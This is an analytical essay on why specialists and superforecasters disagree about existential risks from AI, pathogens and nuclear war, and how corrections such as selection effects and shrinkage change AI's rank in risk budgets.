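Specialists on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI give higher risk estimates than superforecasters do, while toxicologists worry less about chemicals than the public does. At least six explanations could account for such gaps, and whose numbers to use depends on which explanations are right. If specialists know more, an outsider should move towards their estimate. If alarm brought them into the field, or helps them earn a living there, the outsider should give their estimate less weight.

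| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection into the field | Future specialists already give high estimates before they study the hazard |
| Better knowledge | Specialists forecast related events more accurately, and outsiders who learn the same facts move towards them |
| Career incentives | Estimates depend on who employs the forecaster and change when people change jobs |
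| Constant exposure to vivid scenarios | Estimates rise with time spent on the hazard, even when people learn nothing new |
| Shared anchors | Estimates cluster around a few well-known figures and move when people see different figures first |
| Outsiders' reliance on past frequencies | Outsiders do well while trends continue and badly when something unprecedented happens |

### How selection could inflate a field's estimates

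A hypothetical example shows how large a selection effect can be. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 0.1% and nobody has studied it. People's guesses centre on the truth with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds fall between 0.01% and 1%. Only people who guess 1% or more are worried enough to make the hazard their career.

About 16% of people pass that test, and all of them put the risk at 1% or more. Assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the median entrant is 1.41 standard deviations above the centre, which gives an estimate of 0.1% × 10^1.41, or about 2.6%. The median estimate in the new field is therefore about 26 times too high, even though nobody in it has exaggerated.

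If opinions had a standard deviation of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, the same entry rule would have much less effect.

| Spread of opinion | Median entrant | Overrating by entrants | Median of everyone else | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2.6% | 26 times | 0.063% | 41 |
| 0.3 orders of magnitude | 0.26% | 2.6 times | 0.087% | 3 |

The gap ratio is larger than the entrants' error because removing the most worried people leaves the outsiders' median slightly too low.

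Real careers also depend on talent, money and luck, but these don't remove the effect. If half the entrants had joined for unrelated reasons and held typical opinions, the field's median with the wider spread would still be about 1.2%, or 12 times too high.

Selection should distort estimates most where opinions vary most, which is usually where there is least data. That fits the evidence fairly well. Climate specialists and superforecasters expected almost the same warming, while specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by the largest ratios on extinction from pathogens and AI. But we would see the same pattern if specialists knew more, because private knowledge matters most where there is little public evidence.

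The example also assumes that uninformed opinion centres on the truth. If the true risk were 2.6%, the same entry rule would produce a field whose median was exactly right, and a survey would give the same results. The people who enter might also be worried because they have noticed a real danger, and selection would then bring in the best-informed people along with the most alarmed.

### Selection among the outsiders

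Superforecasters chose whether to take part in the 2022 tournament too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that three superforecasters had declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away to spend the time reducing the risks. If both groups lost their most extreme members, the tournament understated the gap between the two communities. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, because the tournament's estimates resembled those from earlier expert surveys.

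Selection could also have widened the gap. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggested that forecasters who put the risk from AI above 1% may already have left forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining superforecasters would then give lower estimates than skilled forecasters in general. Another commenter pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which gave much higher estimates for AI than the tournament's superforecasters did, so people who are good at short-range forecasting evidently don't all give low estimates.

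### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy, a field outside risk research, shows how far specialists can differ from their colleagues. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 73% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism and 15% theism, but about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism.

Someone who deferred to specialists in the philosophy of religion would conclude that God probably exists, since 72% of them are theists, compared with 15% of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments best, but religious belief is also an obvious reason to take up the subject. For selection to explain the whole difference, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialize in it (72/28 divided by 15/85). That ratio is large but believable, because many atheists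 think the main question is settled and would rather work on something else.

The survey shows that a specialist majority is weak evidence until we know what its members believed when they started. The specialists may still be right, and studying the subject may affect what people believe.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because many people acquire a religion in childhood, long before they read any philosophy, but few grow up fearing AI. People who enter AI safety have usually met some of the arguments first and found them convincing. Their initial worry may therefore already reflect some knowledge, though they may also be too easily persuaded by that kind of argument.

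### Does alarm pay?

One commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers, because their job security and place in society depend on the risk being high.

Another replied that AI safety would not make a list of the top 1,000 careers for becoming rich and famous. This is a fair point about why people enter the field, but it doesn't address their incentives once they are in it. After ten years of work on a hazard, a person may have a lot to lose by deciding that it is minor, even if another career would have paid better.

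A further reply was that the incentive story is too easy to vary, since nuclear war or climate change could replace AI in it. By the same reasoning, AI developers have a motive to understate the risk, because their profits and status are safer if people think the technology is harmless. This does not refute the charge, because safety researchers could be exaggerating the danger while developers play it down. But we can't tell whose estimate is wrong just from knowing that both sides have a motive.

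The charge of bias can be tested by comparing people in the same field who have different things at stake. Toxicologists in industry were less worried about chemicals than those in universities, and nuclear specialists at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts than those in government. Both differences are consistent with the effect of incentives, but people also choose employers who share their outlook.

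Incentives do not easily explain why machine-learning researchers give higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters. The researchers' careers depend on AI, so their interests should push their estimates down. Yet their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, while the tournament's superforecasters, who had no such stake, put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The outcomes and periods differ, but if incentives did lower the researchers' answers, removing that bias would widen the gap.

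The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, has considered career incentives too. But with Karger and colleagues, he attributed the lack of agreement in the tournament to people looking for evidence that confirms their views, which they can do without a financial motive.

### A test of crying wolf

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive explanation directly. They expected specialists to see too many threats in their own subject, because false alarms would make their knowledge seem more important.

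In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. By 2022 the deadlines for all these forecasts had passed.

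Participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons on average, but specialists did so less than the others. When specialists gave more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other participants. Their forecasts below 50% were also wrong less often, with 2% missing a country that did go nuclear, compared with 4% of the others'. On borders, both groups' estimates were slightly too low on average, and specialists were no more accurate than the others.

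So specialists did not raise more false alarms than outsiders in either subject. The specialists Senator Lugar surveyed expected far too many new nuclear powers, but these results suggest outsiders might have expected even more.

The study has serious limits, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. The samples were small, and participants had about a minute per country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study could not have detected a bias that raised estimates from 0.1% to 3%, because participants were told to round both to zero.

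### Vivid scenarios and shared anchors

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can imagine it easily, and specialists spend their working lives imagining disasters in detail. If this alone raised their estimates, several months of arguing about extinction should have made the tournament's participants more worried.

The AI forecasts moved the other way. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The specialists' median was therefore 12 times the superforecasters' at first and about 8 times at the end. Karger did not want to make much of the change, partly because news during the tournament may have caused it. The change is also a weak test of vividness, since the participants read counterarguments along with the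 scenarios and the specialists had had years of exposure before the tournament.

The evidence that specialists anchor on the same estimates is better. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. If many specialists start from Ord's figure, their agreement is partly one opinion counted several times. Shared anchors also weaken Karger's reason for trusting the expert sample, because tournament experts who had read the earlier surveys could match their results even if the sample was unusual.

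Anchors influenced members of the public even more. Their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after the organisers showed them the probabilities of eight or ten known rare events. Their estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which explains why accounts of the experiment give different figures.

The lower answers weren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the smallest one left. They seem to have used the smallest number available to mean "very unlikely".

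Even well-informed people can attach surprising numbers to words like "optimist". Karger described an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters may likewise come from how each group uses small numbers.

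### Specialists inside and outside their fields

The nuclear and border forecasts came from the project behind Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In that project, specialists forecast political and economic events both inside and outside their own areas, mostly one to five years ahead. The Long Now Foundation gives the popular version of the result, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and that ordinary people who follow the news routinely beat them.

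Tetlock and colleagues say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the specialists did. The book found that knowing a subject well added little accuracy, but not that specialists were as bad as chance. The specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields who were forecasting outside their own areas. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

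The 25-year results suggest that whether specialists forecast better than others depends on the subject. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Nobody has found a rule for predicting whether AI or engineered pandemics will be more like nuclear weapons or borders in this respect.

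The evidence that superforecasters outperform experts is also weaker than many people think. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* noted that the study usually cited for this claim combined the two groups' forecasts differently. An algorithm pooled the amateur forecasters' answers, while the experts traded in a prediction market with few participants. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Pooling can improve accuracy a great deal, so the difference in the original comparison may have come from the algorithm as much as from the forecasters' skill.

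### The 2025 check

The 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 allow a more direct comparison of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

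But the rough equality between superforecasters and specialists did not extend to AI. The table below gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
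| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models led to all four outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent. If they were, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1 (the product of the four ratios). If they are counted as a single outcome, the ratio is closer to the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 that each question gives alone.

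This is evidence that specialists knew something about AI that superforecasters did not. It also counts against the idea that specialists exaggerate everything about their subject, since they underestimated progress.

The climate questions suggest that specialists may instead be optimistic about their own field's technologies. Climate specialists expected more progress in making clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide than superforecasters did, and were further from the truth. AI specialists also expected more from their field's technologies than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate. With so few questions, we can't tell whether the AI specialists knew more or were optimistic and happened to be right.

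### Relying on the past

In the Forecasting Research Institute's check, two simple assumptions did better than the typical individual forecaster: that nothing would change, and that the current trend would continue. They did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. People who rely on past frequencies will look skilful over such a period, but the same habit would leave them unprepared for a hazard with no precedent.

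Forecasts about the economy suggest that superforecasters rely on the past more than AI specialists do. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the technology. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that specialists expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. But specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

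The specialists' figure is roughly 8 to 12 times the superforecasters', similar to the ratio of about 8 for extinction from AI. A boom on that scale is not in itself a disaster, so pessimism or dwelling on vivid catastrophes can't easily explain why the specialists' figure is so much higher. More likely, superforecasters doubt that anything will change the world so fast, or specialists overestimate how much AI matters, for good or ill. Both explanations could be partly true.

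### Assumptions that divide both groups

Dividing people into specialists and outsiders can hide the most important disagreement. In the 1997 survey, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. Nuclear specialists and the other participants gave almost the same average estimate, 40% and 42% respectively.

Participants' beliefs about deterrence made a large difference to their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues asked them to rate deterrence from extremely fragile to extremely robust, and those who thought it fragile gave much higher forecasts. The correlation was 0.77 in absolute value, so the ratings account for about 59% of the variation in the 100-year forecasts. Beliefs about deterrence can't explain the gap in every survey, because nuclear specialists and superforecasters held similar views on it in 2024 and their forecasts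 still differed fivefold.

Karger similarly thinks the evidence suggests that disagreement about AI risk stems more from long-standing differences in worldview, such as views about how fragile society is and how well governments respond to new dangers, than from different expectations for the next few years. Such views could come from temperament, politics or experience, and people might hold them before choosing a career. If so, the effects of selection and knowledge would be hard to separate even in principle, because the same worldview would affect both which field people enter and how they interpret what they learn there.

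### From short-range accuracy to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Everyone else therefore can't settle on an estimate of those risks by following the people with the best short-range record.

Karger had expected a muddled result before the data came in. He compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third and found that their short-range forecasts hardly differed. If two people make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show whose view is right. He added that an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so early data can fit both views.

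Predicting AI progress is also only one step in estimating the probability of extinction. Superforecasters were wrong about the benchmarks and have to revise their timelines, but they can still believe that societies will manage powerful AI safely. Even assuming that general AI would exist by 2070, they put the probability of extinction at only about 1%.

Researchers have few older forecasts they can use to study how well forecasting skill lasts. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, quoting a review from the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that past long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and the facts needed to check their forecasts can be hard to find.

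The 25-year study is an exception, and its results are mildly encouraging. Everyone's forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, where specialists had an advantage from the start. Knowledge that helps over five years may therefore still help over 25. However, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions with a fair chance of success. About 12% of the nuclear forecasts and 23% of the border forecasts concerned changes that did happen within 25 years, so participants had relevant cases to learn from, but there are no such cases for human extinction.

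A forecast for 2100 also requires arithmetic that short-range questions don't test. Someone who puts a hazard at a constant 0.1% a year should give 0.5% for five years and about 7% for the 74 years to 2100. Most participants in the 25-year study who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, though nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. Outsiders who make this mistake will underrate distant risks even if they judge the next five years correctly.

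When no catastrophe occurs, forecasters can score well just by giving low probabilities, even if they know no more than others. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance of nuclear use within 25 years, compared with 18% from the others. No use occurred, so the specialists scored better, but that outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under an 11% forecast as under an 18% one (0.89/0.82). If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on these forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

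Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it heavily penalizes people who give tiny probabilities to events that then happen. If a catastrophe occurred, forecasters who had given it 0.1% and 3% would have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.941, but their logarithmic penalties would be 6.9 and 3.5. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a better reason to take small probabilities seriously, though no one could apply it after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

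More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Either answer would be stronger evidence of how fast AI is advancing than of whether it will kill people.

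### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing data are people's risk estimates from before they entered a field. Researchers could survey students early and follow them for ten years, but so few would go on to study extinction risk that the sample would have to be very large. A smaller study could survey everyone who applies to a training programme on AI safety or biosecurity, then compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

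Accepted and rejected applicants would both have been worried enough to apply, so prior alarm could not explain a difference that appeared later. If the two groups still gave similar estimates after five years, and both were well above the general public, selection would probably explain most of the gap. If only the accepted applicants became more worried, something inside the field would have caused the change. Asking current specialists what they used to believe is a poor substitute for this comparison, because people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

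People who leave a field could help researchers distinguish knowledge from incentives. A biologist who moves to an unrelated job keeps most of what they know but no longer needs funders to worry about pandemics. If their estimate of pandemic risk drops soon afterwards, it becomes more likely that incentives had raised it. Researchers would need an estimate recorded before the person decided to leave. They should also focus on people who left for outside reasons, such as the end of a grant, since others may have left because they had stopped worrying.

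Anchoring is the easiest explanation to test. Survey organisers could show a random half of the specialists and superforecasters the list of rare events that changed the public's answers so much. If the gap ratio were smaller in that half than in the other, part of the disagreement would come from how the two groups use small numbers. The test would take one afternoon and a few dozen volunteers from each group, although a shift of twofold or less would be hard to detect with so few people.

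## What correcting for the gap does to AI's rank and to risk budgets

Until someone runs such tests, we can't know how much of the gap between specialists and outsiders is bias, but we can work out how a given amount of bias would change the ranking of hazards. AI would drop in the ranking only if people overrate it by more than they overrate the other hazards.

### How much extra overrating it would take

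Toby Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known risk budget with AI at the top. The table gives his estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years, as listed in Aird's (2020) database of such estimates.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Every estimate divided by 5 | Extra overrating of AI needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2% | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.67% | 3 times |
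| Other human-made hazards, including nanotechnology | 2% | 0.4% | 5 times |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.02% | 100 times |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.02% | 100 times |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.002% | 1,000 times |
| Total, including hazards not listed | 16.7% | 3.3% | – |

Dividing every estimate by five cuts the total from 16.7% to 3.3%, but AI still ranks first and makes up 60% of the total. Dividing them all by any other factor would also leave AI's rank and share unchanged. If Ord's pandemic figure is four times too high, his AI figure would have to be more than twelve times too high for AI to rank below pandemics.

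Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three. He warns that his estimates are only meant "to show the right order of magnitude", so even on his own terms it is uncertain which risk is larger, and one field could easily overrate its risk three times as much as the other. His estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of a hundred, and it is hard to imagine a difference in overrating that large.

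The 2022 tournament gives some idea of how much the gap differs between fields. Suppose the superforecasters were right about every hazard, and Ord's figures were too high by the same factors as the specialists' medians. Dividing his figures by the specialist-to-superforecaster ratios for extinction (7.9 for AI, 100 for engineered pathogens and 7.4 for nuclear weapons) gives 1.3% for AI, 0.03% for pandemics and 0.01% for nuclear war. Using the ratios for catastrophe instead (5.6, 3.8 and 2) gives 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.05%, so AI ranks first in both cases.

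### Replacing specialists with superforecasters

We can also leave Ord out and rank the tournament's own medians for 2100.

| Outcome and group | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, each hazard's specialists | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | First, by 3 times |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | First, by 5 times |
| Catastrophe, each hazard's specialists | 12% | 8% | 3% | First, by 1.5 times |
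| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | Second, at about half the nuclear figure |

Someone who distrusts specialists and uses the superforecasters' figures instead should be more confident that AI ranks first for extinction risk. AI's lead grows because the superforecasters' estimate falls much further below the specialists' for pathogens than for AI, which puts nuclear war second.

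For catastrophe, the same switch puts nuclear war first, because AI specialists' estimate was only 1.5 times the nuclear specialists', while the gap ratio for AI was 2.8 times the gap ratio for nuclear weapons.

The effect of the correction depends on what the ranking is for. A government that mainly wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths should rank risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe, and there the superforecasters' figures favour working on nuclear war, while someone who cares most about whether humanity survives should rank them by their chance of causing extinction.

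The ranking also depends on the date. For a catastrophe by 2030, nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 1% and AI specialists gave AI 0.35%, so nuclear war came first even when specialists rated their own hazard. For 2050, AI was ahead, 5% to 3.4%. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe at all three dates and for extinction by 2030.

These forecasts are from October 2022, and the superforecasters' ranking depended on AI developing slowly. Hadshar reports that assuming general AI by 2070 raised their median for extinction from AI more than fourfold, from 0.225% among those who answered the final survey. The same assumption tripled the AI specialists' median from 2% to 6%. Nobody asked how it would change the forecasts for catastrophe, but the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI would only have to rise 1.9 times to pass their 4% for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters who now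 expect general AI much sooner may already rank AI first for both extinction and catastrophe.

### Why medians make a poor budget

Adding up a row of the table above doesn't give a reliable risk budget, because the medians for separate hazards need not sum to the median for the total risk. If three forecasters each see a 9% risk from a different hazard and none from the other two, the median for every hazard is zero, but all three put the total at 9%.

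The tournament's organisers asked about total extinction risk separately. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. AI therefore makes up 81% of their risk budget if we use the sum, or 38% if we use the total they gave.

Taking each hazard's estimate from its own specialists also inflates the total risk. Suppose AI, pandemics and nuclear war each carry a 1% risk, and each field's specialists double the figure for their own hazard but get the other two right. Any one specialist's risk budget then adds up to 4%, but a table combining each field's estimate of its own hazard adds up to 6%, because it includes all three exaggerations.

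The tournament's medians don't show this pattern consistently. For catastrophe, the specialists' figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to about 24%, while *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's total as 20%. Own-field bias could explain the excess, but so could overlap, since two catastrophes can happen in the same century. For extinction, the specialists' figures add up to 4.6%, which is less than the median expert's total of 6%.

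Replacing a single estimate can change the ranking. In a model from Aird's database, David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after a nuclear war, estimated that the danger of a full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% a year, which would compound to 25% over a century. Anders Sandberg, who studies many kinds of catastrophic risk, adapted the model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% over a century. Lost potential is not the same as the chance of an existential catastrophe, but anyone who confused the two and put Denkenberger's figure into Ord's budget would rank nuclear war well above AI.

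A fairer table would take the estimate for each hazard from experts on the other hazards, so that no experts would be rating the hazard they study. General pessimism among experts could still inflate the total.

The choice of group also affects which hazard comes second. The specialists' own median estimates of extinction risk are higher for pathogens than for nuclear weapons, although Williams writes that every group ranked biological risk lowest.

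So few specialists answered that this order could easily be due to chance, but it matters for AI's rank. If pandemics are the runner-up, for AI to lose first place, AI specialists would have to overrate their hazard three times as much as biorisk specialists overrate theirs. If Williams is right and nuclear war is the runner-up, the figure is about 5.5 times.

### The case for correcting AI more than its rivals

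So far, we have treated the amount of overrating in each field as unknown. It may well be larger for AI, because selection into a field distorts estimates most where opinions vary most, and opinions vary widely about a technology that nobody has built yet.

Ranking the hazards may add a further distortion. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) applies the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. In one of titotal's examples, threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. Researchers estimate B almost correctly, at 1.1%, but overestimate A eightfold, at 2%, so they wrongly rank A as the greater danger.

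To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher who examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so each tenfold rise in probability cuts the number of threats above that level to a tenth. The researcher's estimate of each threat is the true probability multiplied by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The researcher then ranks the threats by these estimates.

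Across several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher put the top threat at 6.6% when its true probability was 0.00002%. Making the researcher generally pessimistic or optimistic, by up to a factor of 1,000, changed the size of the overestimate but never which threat came first.

The ranking did become less accurate when some estimates were noisier than others. In another version, 50 "grounded" threats had errors of one order of magnitude and 50 "speculative" threats had errors of two. In the typical run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. If his AI estimate is that much noisier than his nuclear one,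 nuclear war could be the greater danger. titotal does not claim that it is, because this depends on how certain Ord is of each figure.

### Replies to the model

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten threats instead of 100, titotal's median overestimate fell to a factor of about 1,000. Cutting the errors by one order of magnitude alone lowered it roughly a hundredfold. Making both changes gives a factor of about 30. Ord published estimates for only about ten hazards, but titotal argues that dangers people considered and dismissed, such as self-replicating nanomachines, should count too.

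A deeper objection is that the model almost rules out serious threats from the start. Under titotal's power law, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. A researcher in the model who estimates a threat at 10% is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever the evidence. Someone who thinks a few technologies might be that dangerous has no reason to accept this assumption.

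titotal picked the 1 in 10 million minimum so that the simulated top estimates would look like the ones people publish. With errors of two orders of magnitude, a much higher minimum would produce top estimates far above Ord's. With smaller errors, the minimum could be higher and some of the threats could be real. So the main disagreement is over how large the errors are. titotal based the figure on how widely experts disagree with one another, which may overstate or understate how far they are from the truth.

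The simulated researchers also guess once and never learn anything more, whereas real researchers go on to study a threat that looks serious and may find their mistake. titotal doubts that this helps much, because no experiment can measure the probability of extinction and the tournament's participants hardly changed their estimates after months of debate. Even if discussion reduced an estimate that was 50,000 times too high by a factor of 100, it would still be 500 times too high. This is a fair point about extinction itself, but researchers can learn about some of the steps that lead to it. On the AI benchmark questions that have since resolved, the tournament's specialists underestimated progress.

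If random errors decided which threat ranked first, different groups should put different threats first. Yet AI keeps appearing at or near the top. titotal attributes this to the groups influencing one another, with early worries about AI spreading from the rationalist community into effective altruism and then to everyone else. Aird similarly warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's estimates.

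James Fodor's estimates are useful here because he is a critic of Ord and has no wish to copy him. He reassessed two of Ord's hazards and, according to Aird, put AI at 0.05% and engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. He cut the pandemic figure much more than the AI figure, so the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk rose from 3 to 250. Hadshar lists Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005%, which would still be above his pandemic figure. Fodor warned that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and his AI figure covers only one route to disaster. But his example shows that a person can reject almost all of the risk Ord assigned to these two hazards and still rank AI above pandemics.

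Some estimates may already include a correction. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, divided its estimate for deworming programmes by about eight because the evidence came mainly from a single trial. titotal found no comparable adjustment in estimates of existential risk. But someone whose first guess for AI was 20% may have lowered it to 5% out of caution without recording the step. Correcting that 5% again would count the same doubt twice.

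### A worked example of shrinkage

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior, meaning what we would believe about the hazard before seeing the estimate. Noisier estimates are moved further.

Suppose the prior for every hazard is 0.1%, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The published estimates are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 0.5% for nuclear war. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate lies a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the way from the prior to the published estimate, where s is the standard deviation of the published estimate's error in orders of magnitude.

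The 10% estimate for AI is two orders of magnitude above the prior. If the estimate's error is one order of magnitude, the correction halves that distance, which gives 1%. If the error is 1.5 orders, only 31% of the distance remains, which gives 0.41%.

| Hazard | Published estimate | Corrected, all errors 1 order | Corrected, unequal errors | Size of unequal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1% | 0.41% | 1.5 orders |
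| Pandemics | 3% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 1 order |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.5 orders |

With equal errors, the estimates move closer together but their order stays the same. With unequal errors, AI drops to second place, although nobody has found a flaw in the argument about AI. If the other two errors stay the same, AI loses first place once its error is above about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and falls to third above about 1.6.

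Participants in the tournament disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons. Leaving out answers of zero and the highest and lowest 5%, their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of roughly 400,000 for AI and nearly 6,000 for nuclear weapons. If the logarithms of the estimates followed a bell curve, the standard deviations would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear weapons.

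Using these as the errors in the example gives 0.33% for AI and 0.20% for nuclear war, so AI still ranks higher. Pandemics would overtake AI if their error were below about 1.4 orders of magnitude. But disagreement is only a rough guide to error, because a group can agree closely and be wrong, and some of the spread in the AI answers may come from how people use very small numbers.

### Who gets to choose the prior?

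The prior matters as much as the errors. The table below repeats the example with the unequal errors and four different priors.

| Prior for every hazard | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.91% | AI |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.57% | AI |
| 0.1% | 0.41% | 0.55% | 0.36% | Pandemics |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.23% | Nuclear war |

Each of the three hazards ranks as the largest risk under some prior, and AI does so under any prior above about 0.44%. A sceptic who starts at 0.01% will rank AI last and a worried person who starts at 1% will rank it first, even if they agree on every published estimate and on how noisy each one is.

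No choice of prior is obviously right. The long history of species surviving natural disasters supports a very low prior for asteroids and volcanoes, but it includes no cases of engineered pathogens or advanced AI. The record of past scares is no better, because we would have to decide which scares count.

A prior of around 10%, which bgarfinkel defends on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps AI ranked first in the example. That is a thousand times the lowest prior in the table, and there is no data that would force someone who holds either one to change it.

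Another option is to let one of the groups choose the prior. Using the superforecasters' extinction estimates would assume the answer, since the dispute is about whether those estimates are too low, even though superforecasters look neutral because they don't work on any of the hazards. The two groups were about equally accurate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check, so their records don't favor either one.

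People can also justify different priors for different hazards. Someone might give AI a higher prior than nuclear war because an AI could adapt to survivors' defences and a bomb can't, or a lower one because nobody has yet built the kind of AI required. But these are arguments about the hazards themselves, so any change they make to the ranking doesn't come from the statistical correction. A sensible compromise is to publish rankings under several priors, so that readers can at least see which conclusions depend on the choice.

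### Budgets that specialists did not write

Own-field bias can directly affect only the estimates people make about their own field. It does not obviously apply to Ord, a generalist who estimated every hazard himself, or to the survey Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at the 2008 Oxford conference, where the same participants answered for every hazard.

| Hazard | 2008 conference, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | Tournament specialists, extinction by 2100 |
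|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | Within the 2% for other hazards | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 19% | 16.7% | 6% (all experts) |

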